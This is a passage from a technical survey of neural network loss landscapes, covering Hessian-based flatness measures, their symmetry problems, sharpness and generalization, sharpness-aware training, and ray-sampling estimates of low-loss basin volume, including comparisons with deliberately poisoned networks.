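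Böttcher and Wheeler drew 10,000 random slices through artificial saddle points where the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues are all 1 or −1. The fluctuation in the table is the standard deviation of the curvature along one random direction, which equals √(2(λ₁² + … + λₙ²)).

| Eigenvalues of 1 | Eigenvalues of −1 | Sum | Fluctuation | Slices that show a saddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 45 | about 70% |
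| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 60 | about 0.5% |
| 800 | 200 | 600 | 45 | practically none |

In the second case, 800 of the 1,800 curved directions lead downhill, yet 199 plots out of 200 fail to show a saddle.

Averaging over random directions also hides how thin a region is. For example, a region in 10,000 dimensions can have curvature 100 in 100 directions and zero in the other 9,900. For a loss rise of 0.005, its half-width is 0.01 in the thin directions and unlimited in the flat ones. The curvature along a random unit direction averages 100 × 100/10,000 = 1, with a spread of about 14 percent, so the measured half-width is close to 0.1 almost every time. The region therefore looks like a ball of radius 0.1, although it doesn't have that half-width in any of its principal directions. Fort and Jastrzebski observed the same effect in their toy model, where random probing near a wedge seemed to show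 a round well.

Real networks behave similarly. For a ResNet-56 with 855,770 weights, Böttcher and Wheeler found that the smallest Hessian eigenvalue was −16.4 and the largest was 5,007.9. For a DenseNet-121 with about 7 million weights, the values were −109.1 and 1,937.5. Both networks appeared to be at a minimum when the loss was plotted along random directions, but at a saddle point when it was plotted along the eigenvectors of these two eigenvalues. Moving the DenseNet's weights along the direction of most negative curvature cut the training loss by more than a factor of ten.

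Li and colleagues warned that a convex-looking plot only means that positive curvature dominates. As a check, they compared the smallest and largest eigenvalues across their plots, and reported that negative curvature stayed below 1 percent of positive curvature over a large part of the DenseNet plot. In Böttcher and Wheeler's figures for the trained DenseNet, the ratio is 5.6 percent. Even a small ratio does not rule out a useful downhill direction, because it doesn't measure how far the loss keeps falling.

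Plots along random directions also miss other trained networks and most of the path that training took, because a random direction in such a large space is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction. Li, Li and Zhan (2024), in *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, found that random directions almost always showed a single valley, while a line towards a separately trained network showed a second valley behind a barrier. They also re-examined the jagged landscapes that Li, Xu and colleagues had plotted for deep networks without skip connections (shortcuts that carry signals past layers). The 110-layer network had hardly trained, with 10.09 percent accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For the 56-layer network, the jagged parts lay almost entirely above the loss of random guessing, so they are little evidence of the shape of its low-loss region.

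Random slices remain useful for tracking average curvature. Zhou and colleagues used the same random direction at each stage of training and saw the valley widen, which fits a falling sum of eigenvalues. They needed a separate calculation to show that the largest eigenvalues were falling too. Using eigenvectors as the axes does not always reveal more than using random directions. When Li, Li and Zhan used two directions of strong positive curvature as the axes, the plot looked like the bowl from random directions.

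## Curvature as a measure of flatness

Multiplying the half-widths √(2ε/λᵢ) of the ellipsoid gives a formula for the volume of a basin:

V = cₙ·(2ε)^(n/2) / √(det H).

Here cₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and det H is the determinant of the Hessian, the product of its eigenvalues λᵢ. Only the determinant differs between two minima of the same network at the same threshold ε.

Most measures of flatness instead use the trace, which gives the average effect of noise, or the largest eigenvalue, which gives the worst case. Adding independent random noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the loss on average by ½σ² times the trace. Within a distance r of the minimum, the loss rises by at most ½r²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Two minima with two weights each show how much the three measures can disagree.

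| Curvatures | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Determinant | Area of the ellipse at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0.01 | 100.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.063 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.031 |

The first minimum is far sharper by the trace and the largest eigenvalue, yet its ellipse is twice as large. Halving any curvature multiplies the volume by √2, whether that curvature falls from 2,000 to 1,000 or from 0.002 to 0.001, but the second change barely affects the trace. Volume therefore depends heavily on the many small eigenvalues, which are the hardest to measure. The trace is much easier to estimate because it is n times the average curvature along random directions.

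### Directions without curvature

A single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and the volume infinite. For example, the loss x₁² + x₂² in a space with three weights has curvatures 2, 2 and 0, and its low-loss region is an infinitely long cylinder.

Multiplying only the nonzero eigenvalues in effect gives every flat direction the same arbitrary width. For the cylinder, the product determines the area of the cross-section, which cannot be compared with the volume of a region that is curved in all three directions. A zero eigenvalue also doesn't prove that the loss stays constant along a direction. The loss x⁴ has zero curvature at x = 0, but it passes 0.01 at x ≈ 0.32. The learning coefficient handles such cases because it doesn't assume that the loss is quadratic.

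The usual repair is to add a constant c to every eigenvalue. If training penalizes large weights with a term ½c‖w‖², this is exactly right, because the penalty adds c to every curvature. Otherwise, c can stand for the limited spread of the initial weights. Suppose their variance is σ², and give the region a soft edge by weighting each point by e^(−L/ε). A direction of curvature λ then has an effective width proportional to

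√(ε / (λ + ε/σ²)),

so c = ε/σ². This treats the trained network as if it were at the centre of the initial distribution, and it leaves ε to choose.

The choice of c can decide which basin is estimated to be larger. Suppose one minimum has 1,000 directions of curvature 100, another has 2,000 directions of curvature 1, and all their other directions are flat. With c = 0.001, the estimated volume of the first basin is about 10⁵⁰⁰ times that of the second. With c = 0.1, the second is about 10⁴⁵⁹ times larger than the first. The order flips near c = 0.01.

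Real networks are prone to this problem because most of their measured curvatures are close to zero. Estimates of the eigenvalue distribution also blur the smallest values, so c has to be well above the resolution of the method. The estimated volume therefore depends partly on the measuring technique.

### The same function at different curvatures

Rescaling the weights can also change the curvature without changing the function. In the single ReLU unit from the previous section, with loss ½(vw − 1)², moving from (v, w) = (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the Hessian trace, v² + w², from 2 to 100.01. The other eigenvalue is zero, so the trace is also the largest eigenvalue, and the quadratic approximation gives a low-loss region of infinite area at both points. Adding c = 0.01 to each eigenvalue makes the areas finite, but the area at (1, 1) is then about seven times the area at (10, 0.1).

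*Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* uses rescaling to build arbitrarily sharp copies of a network. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many Hessian eigenvalues at once, so counting the large ones does not avoid the problem. Rescaling also affects a measure from Keskar and colleagues, the largest rise in loss within a small ball around the minimum. It can shrink the first layer until the ball includes a network whose first-layer weights are all zero. That network gives the same output for every input, so the measured rise can be large even though rescaling leaves the original network's outputs unchanged. The paper found no similar way to manipulate a variant that searches only a random subspace.

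By this argument, a good network can be made to look sharp, but a bad network cannot always be made to look flat. In the toy unit with vw = 1, v² + w² can grow without limit but never falls below 2. This asymmetry depends on how the network stores its weights. Weight normalization stores a weight vector as a length and an unnormalized direction, and scaling the direction vector can make any minimum arbitrarily flat or sharp.

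### Measures that correct for symmetries

Reordering units leaves the trace, the largest eigenvalue and the determinant of the Hessian unchanged, so corrections to these measures mainly address rescaling. Adaptive sharpness perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. In the toy unit, this multiplies the Hessian's two diagonal entries, w² and v², by v² and w², so both equal 1 everywhere on the curve vw = 1. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that adaptive sharpness is also unchanged by the rescalings in networks with batch or layer normalization and between the query and key weights of attention layers.

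Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its last layer by a large number drives both the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness towards zero without changing any classification. Dividing the outputs by their spread removes this dependence.

A second approach measures curvature relative to the Fisher matrix G, which describes how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H. A change of coordinates affects both matrices in the same way, so its effect on the trace cancels. However, G has an inverse only if every small change in the weights affects the predictions. Moving along the curve vw = 1 leaves the predictions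 unchanged, so the theory excludes the networks in which the problem arose. The experiments keep only the diagonal of each matrix and add a small constant to G, and the paper acknowledges that this version is only approximately invariant. The paper's generalization bound, as printed, gets weaker as sharpness falls, which contradicts the paper's description of it.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) treats all equivalent copies of a network as a single point and takes the trace of the Hessian in this smaller space. For the toy unit, the space has one coordinate, s = vw, and the loss ½(s − 1)² has curvature 1. The curvature depends on how one measures distance in this space. If the correct slope were 2, the curvature would be 1 with s as the coordinate but 4 with log s.

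The table compares these measures on the toy unit, using a constant of 0.01 in the Fisher version.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) | Symmetries removed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 | reordering | rescaling |
| Adaptive sharpness (trace version) | 2 | 2 | reordering, rescaling | output scale; changes that mix weights, such as those in attention layers |
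| Fisher sharpness, diagonal estimate | 1.98 | 1.50 | reordering; rescaling approximately | changes that mix weights |
| Quotient flatness | 1 | 1 | the symmetries one chooses to divide out | all others, and the choice of distance |

Simplifying an invariant measure for practical use can remove its invariance. Relative flatness combines a layer's curvature with the size of its weights, and one common shortcut is an upper bound calculated from the last layer. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) points out that adding the same number to the weights of every class does not change the predicted probabilities. With one input feature equal to 1 and two classes, weights of 0 and 0.69 give probabilities of ⅓ and ⅔, and so do weights of 10 and 10.69. But the shortcut is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.48 in the first case and 214 in the second.

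Subtracting the average weight from every class removes only this symmetry, so rescaling different hidden units by different factors still changes the shortcut. In Opazo's tests on modular addition, the corrected bound remained more than 100 times larger than the exact quantity. The uncorrected error is modest in ordinary training, at 10 to 12 percent in five ResNets before weight decay reduced it further. But setting one class's weights to zero, a standard convention in statistics, roughly doubled the value.

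### Sharpness and test error

Interest in sharpness revived after 2016, when Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches gave worse test results and sharper minima. Jiang and colleagues later found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization in many small image classifiers, although others objected that the study's method could hide failures. Adaptive sharpness correlated with generalization even more strongly, but this result also came from small datasets.

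Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested it on larger models. They measured the agreement between sharpness and test error by rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower. A value of 1 means the sharper model always has the higher error.

| Models | Result |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 percent | close to zero or negative |
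| 72 versions of the image model CLIP, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | no useful prediction on ImageNet; flatter models did worse on unusual images |
| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned with different random seeds | at most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the comparison |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | −0.68 without normalizing the outputs |

For the two CIFAR-10 rows, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 networks of each kind and kept those with at most 1 percent training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharper networks tended to have higher test errors. This relationship did not hold when they compared networks across groups.

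The learning rate partly explains this. Higher learning rates led to flatter minima, which can help when training a ResNet from scratch. But when fine-tuning CLIP, high learning rates damage features the model has already learned from a much larger dataset, so the flatter models do worse on unusual images.

The right measure also depends on the data. In a simple linear model with coefficients βᵢ, one version of average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of |βᵢ|, while the worst-case version equals the largest |βᵢ|. For the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), both are 1. For (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), the sum is 1.6 and the maximum is 0.4, so the first solution is flatter by the sum and the second is flatter by the maximum. The sum is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and the maximum is better if all of them do. Even with a suitable measure, the correlation across 200 such models was about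 0.8.

Newer proposals keep the Hessian but summarize it differently. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025) use a soft rank, which roughly counts the eigenvalues well above zero. They show that it captures the expected gap between training and test loss for large samples if the network's confidence is accurate and its errors are unrelated to the derivatives of its output. The soft rank is still useful for less well-calibrated networks if they are not too overconfident. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a strong correlation between its new measure and generalization. Adaptive sharpness had similar support before the tests on larger models, so success on one collection of networks is limited evidence.

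### What the flattest solutions can do

Even if flatness correlates only weakly with generalization among trained networks, the very flattest solutions may still generalize. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested this on inputs of d numbers, each 1 or −1, where the correct answer is the product of the first two. They proved that, given on the order of d·log d examples, every two-layer ReLU network without biases that fits the data with the smallest possible trace generalizes well.

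Adding biases changes the result. Each input is a corner of a d-dimensional cube, and a unit with a bias can respond to only one corner. A network can therefore memorize the training set with one unit per example. Wen and colleagues proved that such a network is among the flattest solutions, yet it fails on every input outside the training set. Another network with the same architecture and minimal trace generalizes perfectly. Without biases, the boundary of each unit has to pass through the origin, so with enough examples a unit can no longer respond to only one of them.

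*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) shows that flat solutions can generalize poorly even in convex problems, which have no barriers or separate valleys. In its example, the training loss is zero throughout a ball around one solution, but the loss on new data is large. A sharp solution to the same problem generalizes as well as possible.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, object that this example uses artificial losses and requires some input coordinate to be zero in every training input. They studied two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and answers that depend on only a few directions in the input. They compared each solution in its flattest rescaled form to remove the effect of rescaling. For ReLU networks with d inputs, the trace is then roughly √d times the sum of the absolute outgoing weights,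 with each unit's incoming weights scaled to length 1. Units that point in the wrong directions need large outgoing weights to fit the data. With n examples, this makes a broad class of bad solutions at least about √n times sharper than the minimum.

They also give a theorem that all the flattest solutions generalize, provided a small network can closely approximate the correct function and the noise in the answers shrinks as the data grows. But their formula for the trace assumes that each unit's average response on the training set is typical of its response to new inputs. The theorem uses as many examples as input dimensions, and in that case a ReLU network can still memorize the data with one unit per training example, even without biases. A direct calculation shows that such a network has the smallest possible trace, so the theorem is convincing only for networks without memorizing units.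 In experiments with random incoming weights, the flattest solution generalized in most settings, but not when a ReLU network learned a function that depends on only one input direction.

Miyagawa's theory connects quotient flatness to generalization through the smoothness of the learned function. For squared error and an exact fit, low quotient flatness values (meaning low curvature) limit how much the output changes when the training inputs change slightly. If the training inputs cover the data densely enough, this also limits the error on new inputs. A solution that is stable under SGD has a quotient trace of at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate. All 11 stable settings in a small experiment satisfied this limit, but the experiment did not test the link to generalization.

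### Why sharpness-aware training is not proof

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced a training method, SAM, that seeks low loss in a whole neighbourhood of the weights. Each step first moves a distance r in the direction that raises the loss fastest, measures the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

w ← w − η∇L(w + r∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖).

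SAM often improves test accuracy, which many researchers take as evidence for the flatness explanation. But SAM affects all of training after it is switched on, so the resulting networks differ in more than flatness. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) cites a finding that using SAM only late in training helps about as much as using it throughout, which narrows down when the benefit arises without identifying its cause.

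Wen and colleagues separated the two in their experiments with two-layer ReLU networks, using SAM with one example per step.

| Architecture | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | yes |
| Biases | no | no |
| Biases and simplified batch normalization | yes | yes |
| Biases and simplified layer normalization | no | yes |

In the last row, some of the flattest networks generalize and others do not, and SAM found one that does. Minimal trace cannot explain why, because both kinds have it. Schliserman and colleagues proved that in some convex problems, SAM fits the training data but ends at a sharp minimum. A slower variant that finds the exact point of highest loss in the neighbourhood reaches a flat minimum, but can still do badly on new data. Ordinary gradient descent generalizes optimally in the same setting.

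A clean test of whether flatness improves generalization would change only flatness. Rescaling changes the raw trace without changing the function, and generalization stays the same. A measure that ignored every symmetry could change only if the function changed, which would also change other properties of the function. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) therefore proposes treating sharpness as a sign of how complex the learned function is, instead of treating flatness as good in itself.

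The closest thing to such a test comes from grokking, where a network memorizes its training data and generalizes only much later. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) cites a study by Han and colleagues in which steering networks away from flat solutions considerably delayed generalization. But Han and colleagues used the shortcut for relative flatness to steer the networks, and Opazo found that the shortcut's effect depends on how a network's weights represent its function. In each of 45 tests, he compared two versions of a classifier that made the same predictions, after shifting the class weights in one to make the shortcut 100 times larger. After one identical training step with the shortcut in the objective, the predictions differed in every pair. With the corrected version, they stayed the same to within rounding error.

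Over longer training on CIFAR-10, steering with the shortcut lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Accuracy recovered after Opazo stopped the steering and the optimizer settings changed as scheduled. The runs did not consistently show memorization followed by delayed generalization. In five further pairs of runs, he used only shifts that do not affect predictions to keep the shortcut's value about 100 times higher in one network than in the other. Both networks in each pair began to generalize at the same step.

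## Estimating volume along random rays

The Hessian describes the loss only close to a trained network, and its volume formula depends on small eigenvalues that are hard to measure. Huang and colleagues took a more direct approach. They measured how far one can move from the network in random directions before the loss gets too high, and calculated a volume from those distances. The procedure is:

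1. Choose a loss threshold and a trained network, the anchor.
2. Draw a random direction u, with all directions equally likely.
3. Move along u until the loss reaches the threshold, and record the distance r(u).
4. Raise this distance to the power n, the number of weights.
5. Repeat for many directions, average the results, and multiply by cₙ, the volume of a ball of radius 1.

Huang and colleagues used 3,000 directions. Fan and colleagues used 500, and one volume estimate took them 50,000 passes through the dataset, or 100 per direction.

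To see why this gives a volume, divide the region into narrow cones that start at the anchor. A cone that covers a share p of all directions contains the same share of any ball around the anchor, so its volume up to distance r is p·cₙrⁿ. If the loss stays below the threshold up to r(u) in that cone, the cone contributes p·cₙr(u)ⁿ. Adding up all the cones gives

V = cₙ · E[r(u)ⁿ],

where E is the average over all directions. For a square with sides of length 2 and the anchor in the middle, the average of r² is 4/π. A disc of radius 1 has area π, so the formula gives the correct area of 4.

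### What lies behind a bend

Each ray stops where the loss first crosses the threshold, so the formula measures only the largest star-shaped set about the anchor. Sampling more rays does not recover the missing volume. In the product of 100 rings from an earlier section, even a perfect average over all directions would capture only about one part in 10¹⁰⁶ of the volume.

Fan and colleagues calculated the visible part exactly for the strip between two hyperbolas from earlier sections. If the product of the two weights can range from 0.9 to 1.1, their formula gives a visible area of about 0.24 from (1, 1), although the whole strip has infinite area. The visible area is the same from (10, 0.1), where the Hessian trace is 50 times larger. Rescaling stretches one axis and shrinks the other by the same factor, so straight lines stay straight and areas don't change.

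Fan and colleagues leave open whether this holds in higher dimensions. By the same reasoning, it holds only if a unit has as many incoming weights as outgoing ones. For a unit with 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones multiplies the visible volume by 2⁹⁰. To reduce such effects, both Huang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues scaled their random directions to the size of the network's filters, as in the loss plots described earlier.

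Fan and colleagues also argue that the visible part may be more useful than the whole region. The whole region is often infinite, and networks far apart in it can differ greatly on new data. This reasonably justifies a local measurement, but such a measurement doesn't estimate how much of parameter space the whole region fills.

### Why a typical ray is too short

A second error remains even when the region is convex and every point is visible. Take an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with radius 1 along 500 axes and radius 10 along the other 500, and put the anchor at its centre. Its volume is cₙ times the product of its radii, which makes it as large as 10⁵⁰⁰ balls of radius 1. The distance to the surface in direction u satisfies

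1/r(u)² = u₁²/R₁² + … + uₙ²/Rₙ²,

where the Rᵢ are the radii. The squares uᵢ² add up to 1, and in a random direction about half of this total falls on the short axes. That gives 1/r² ≈ ½·1 + ½·0.01 = 0.505, so r is about 1.41 and r¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10¹⁴⁸. A typical ray therefore puts the volume 352 orders of magnitude too low.

Scherlis and Belrose explain that in many dimensions, r² is almost always close to the harmonic mean of the squared radii (1.98 here), while the volume depends on their geometric mean (10 here). Small values dominate a harmonic mean, so it is below the geometric mean unless all the radii are equal.

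The average over all directions is still correct, because rays near the long axes have enormous values of rⁿ. The table shows how rare such rays become as the number of dimensions grows, when half the axes have radius 1 and half have radius 10. Volumes are given as multiples of the volume of a ball of radius 1.

| Dimensions | True volume | Volume from a typical ray | Share of rays that give the true volume or more |
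|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 19% |
| 20 | 10¹⁰ | about 900 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 100 | 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹³ |
| 1,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 10¹⁴⁸ | 1 in 10¹²² |

Even 10¹²² rays would not be enough in the last case, because averaging divides the one long ray's contribution by the number of rays. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that problems of this kind require roughly e^D samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares how the volume is distributed across directions with how the rays are sampled. With far fewer samples, the estimate is very probably too low. The ellipsoid would need about 10³⁵¹ rays. With 3,000 rays, the estimate would usually be about 10¹⁸⁰, and with a million, about 10¹⁹⁴.

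The estimator is nevertheless unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true star-shaped volume. A few rare, huge estimates make up most of that average, and nearly all the others fall below it. Large overestimates are practically impossible because, by Markov's inequality, a positive, unbiased estimate has at most a 1/k chance of exceeding the true value by a factor of k. An overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude, for example, has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the result as a very reliable lower bound.

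The spread of the estimates is a poor guide to the size of the error. In the ellipsoid, estimates from single rays typically differ from their average by about ten orders of magnitude, while the error is 352 orders of magnitude. If the natural logarithms of these estimates followed a bell curve, adding half their variance would correct the error. That correction adds only 104 orders of magnitude. It falls short because the rare long rays are much longer than a bell curve predicts.

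The problem also gets worse with size. For ellipsoids with these proportions, the error grows in proportion to n, but the spread grows only in proportion to √n. Scherlis and Belrose's printed formula for the variance has an extra factor of n. Their preceding equation gives a variance for the logarithm of about n/2 times Var(λ)/E[λ]², where the λ are the Hessian eigenvalues. This ratio can be very large in real networks because a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest.

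The same difficulty arises in other fields. In *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*, Casiulis and Martiniani (2022) tried to measure the volume of a 64-dimensional cube by drawing 100,000 random points from balls of different sizes around its centre. If they had not known the shape, their best estimate would have been about 50 percent off. Most of the cube's volume lies far from the centre, in its corners, which are long and thin in high dimensions. Their own methods use random walks inside the region instead of rays, as do those in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction* (Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues, 2016).

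For a quadratic loss, the short typical ray has a further consequence. The squared radii are 2ε/λᵢ, where ε is the allowed rise in loss, so the length of a typical ray depends only on the average curvature:

r² ≈ 2εn / (λ₁ + … + λₙ).

The sum in the denominator is the Hessian trace. With a realistic number of rays, the estimate therefore depends mostly on the trace, even though the volume depends on the determinant. As the previous section showed, the trace and determinant can rank minima in opposite orders.

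### Sampling the long directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the sampling error by drawing long directions more often and correcting for having done so. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, that stretches some directions and shrinks others. The determinant of P is 1, so it leaves volumes unchanged. With v = Pu, the estimator becomes

V ≈ cₙ · average of (r/|v|)ⁿ,

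where r is the distance to the threshold in the direction of v and |v| is the length of v.

In the ellipsoid, the ideal P multiplies the 500 short axes by 1/√10 and the 500 long axes by √10. The ratio r/|v| is then √10 in every direction, and a single ray gives exactly 10⁵⁰⁰. A P that stretches the long axes only five times as much as the short ones still helps, and a typical ray gives 10⁴⁵². If P swaps the two ideal factors by mistake, a typical ray gives 10⁻³⁵⁰. Each P is almost certain not to overestimate the volume by much, so one can compare them without knowing the true volume and choose the one with the largest estimate as the most accurate.

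Scherlis and Belrose compared several preconditioners on a network with 4,810 weights that classifies small images of digits, using 3,000 rays. For a quadratic region, the ideal preconditioner is the inverse square root of the Hessian, but using the full Hessian gave results very similar to using no preconditioner. Using only the Hessian's diagonal worked much better, as did an approximation of the diagonal that takes little compute. The average squared gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps for each weight worked about as well. Adam computes these anyway, so the method is practical for large networks.

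Scherlis and Belrose found the failure of the full Hessian surprising. It may have failed because the flattest directions at the anchor are slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the neighbourhood. The hyperbola strip is an extreme case. It is perfectly flat along its tangent at (1, 1), but a straight line in that direction leaves the strip after a distance of 0.45. Misalignment does not explain why stretching only along the weight axes works so much better, and Scherlis and Belrose do not know the reason.

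### Probability in place of volume

Preconditioning cannot help with directions in which a network's behaviour never changes, because the volume is then infinite. In the digits data, for example, several pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them have no effect. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this problem by measuring a region's probability under the distribution of initial weights instead of its volume (see the first section). They replace rⁿ in the formula with an integral of that distribution's density, usually a Gaussian, along the ray. An infinitely long ray then contributes a finite amount.

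This probability also depends on where the neighbourhood lies. In one dimension, a narrow interval two standard deviations from zero has about 0.135 times the probability of an equally wide interval at zero. If a neighbourhood is narrow in 1,000 directions and lies two standard deviations from zero in each, its position alone lowers its probability by a factor of 10⁸⁶⁹. Training can therefore give a network a small local volume by moving its weights far from zero, even if the neighbourhood is wide.

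They also change the condition for staying inside the neighbourhood. Instead of the loss, they mostly use the average KL divergence between the anchor's output probabilities and those of the changed network. Computing this requires inputs but no correct answers. The divergence is zero at the anchor, so the anchor is a minimum even if training has not finished.

The KL condition is stricter than a limit on the loss. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90, and a change in the weights raises this to 0.99. The loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010, so the new network would remain in a low-loss region. But the KL divergence is 0.14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), far above the 0.01 nats that Scherlis and Belrose usually allow. Local volume by KL therefore measures how rare one particular behaviour is, while local volume by loss includes every visible network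 that performs well. The volume hypothesis is more directly about local volume by loss, though Scherlis and Belrose expect local volume by KL to be a good proxy for it.

### What the improved estimator gives

Scherlis and Belrose used this method to get the first section's estimate for Pythia 31M, a chance of one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 bits for each of the model's roughly 31 million weights, while storing a weight in single precision takes only 32 bits. Some of the excess may come from weights that lie far out in the initial distribution, and some may arise because the estimated chance is still too low.

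The Adam preconditioner raised the Pythia estimate by several times the spread of the unpreconditioned samples. Scherlis and Belrose conclude that drawing more rays could not feasibly achieve the same improvement. They also found that, for an image classifier with 3.4 million weights (ConvNeXt), one unusually long ray determined the unpreconditioned estimate and brought it close to most of the preconditioned ones.

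Scherlis and Belrose also varied the KL cutoff. If the KL divergence is quadratic in the distance from the trained parameters, each radius grows as the square root of the cutoff, so the volume grows as the cutoff to the power n/2. Their estimates followed this rule for Pythia, and for ConvNeXt at cutoffs between 0.00001 and 0.01 nats. Studies of the learning coefficient find smaller exponents. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from using KL instead of the training loss, or from using a Gaussian measure.

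Ray sampling could produce the n/2 exponent even if the neighbourhoods are not quadratic in every direction. For the loss x₁² + x₂⁴, the area where the loss is below a small cutoff ε is proportional to ε^(3/4). But along almost any fixed ray, x₁² is the larger term near the anchor, so if r is the distance at which the ray reaches the cutoff, r² is proportional to ε, which gives an exponent of n/2 = 1. The estimate recovers the true exponent only if the sample includes rays very close to the x₂ axis, and in many dimensions a small sample would miss such rays. The n/2 result is therefore weak evidence that the neighbourhoods are quadratic in every direction.

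Some measurements failed for practical reasons. At cutoffs of 10 nats or more, the preconditioned estimates for Pythia fell below the unpreconditioned ones, although a different setting helped. At a cutoff of 0.000001 nats, rounding errors made the estimated volume of one ConvNeXt network drop abruptly. Scherlis and Belrose say it is "still unclear how close our estimates are to the ground truth". They propose that a slower method based on simulated random motion could provide a reference value.

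Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, checked a different sampler against a known theoretical result. They measured low-loss volume at fixed distances from a trained network, starting with random directions and gradually concentrating on those with low loss. On a single-layer model, the estimates approached the theoretical value for very large models as the number of weights rose from 40 to 320.

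Bae and Jeong then studied networks with about 2,500 weights. When the two classes were more mixed in the training data, the low-loss volume shrank at shorter distances from the network. A fixed Hessian cannot explain how the shrinkage varied with distance. With randomly labelled digits, the low-loss share of directions grew again at intermediate distances. In a star-shaped region with a sharp edge, this share cannot grow with distance. But they also count high-loss networks, with less influence, and penalize large weights, so the growth does not prove that the region isn't star-shaped.

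### Poisoned networks

The main use of these estimates has been to compare ordinary networks with deliberately mistrained ones. Huang and colleagues produced such "poisoned" networks, including the one for house numbers in the first section, by also rewarding wrong answers on a separate poison set. If p is the probability that the network gives the correct answer, the training objective is

(1 − β) · average of (−log p) on the training set + β · average of (−log(1 − p)) on the poison set,

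where β is the share of poisoned examples in each batch. A sufficiently large network can bring both parts close to zero.

Bad solutions of this kind are easy to find. Huang and colleagues trained a network to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral, called a swiss roll, and saved it after every tenth pass through the data. They could reach a poisoned network near each saved one that had almost perfect training accuracy but less than 53 percent accuracy on new points, where guessing gives 50 percent. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent on new points. In further experiments on the swiss roll and the house-number photographs, accuracy on new data and the measured radii both fell as they increased β. For the photographs, this produced the gap of at least 10,000 orders of magnitude mentioned earlier.

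Scherlis and Belrose found the same ordering for ConvNeXt on CIFAR-10 with their improved estimator. At the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller local volume than the unpoisoned one, with or without the preconditioner. This was true on held-out images and on the clean training images, where the two networks behave almost identically.

Earlier in training, until about step 30,000, the poisoned network had the larger local volume. Scherlis and Belrose explain that poisoning at first only slowed learning, and networks that have learned less tend to have larger volumes. The order reversed at about the time the loss on the validation images and the loss on the poison set diverged strongly. A larger local volume can therefore mean that a network generalizes better or that it has learned less.

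Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the original estimator. The poisoned networks again had smaller volumes, and adding even about 3 percent more poisoned data made a noticeable difference. There were a few exceptions on CIFAR-10 when there was little poisoned data.

A poisoned network has to fit more examples than an ordinary one, and this could shrink its low-loss region whether or not the extra answers are wrong. Testing this requires training a network on extra examples with correct answers.

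### More data, better networks, smaller regions

Fan and colleagues ran this test by training one network on a small dataset and others on larger datasets that included it. They then measured each network's volume using only the loss on the small dataset, which all the networks fit.

The networks trained on more data generalized much better but had smaller volumes. On MNIST, a simple network trained on 60 images classified 67.5 percent of new images correctly, while one trained on all 60,000 classified 97.7 percent correctly. Fan and colleagues measured the loss of both networks on the 60 images and found that the second network's loss crossed the threshold after smaller random changes. Its average, shortest and longest distances to the threshold were all smaller, at every threshold they tried. So a larger volume does not always go with better generalization, even among networks that fit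 the same data.

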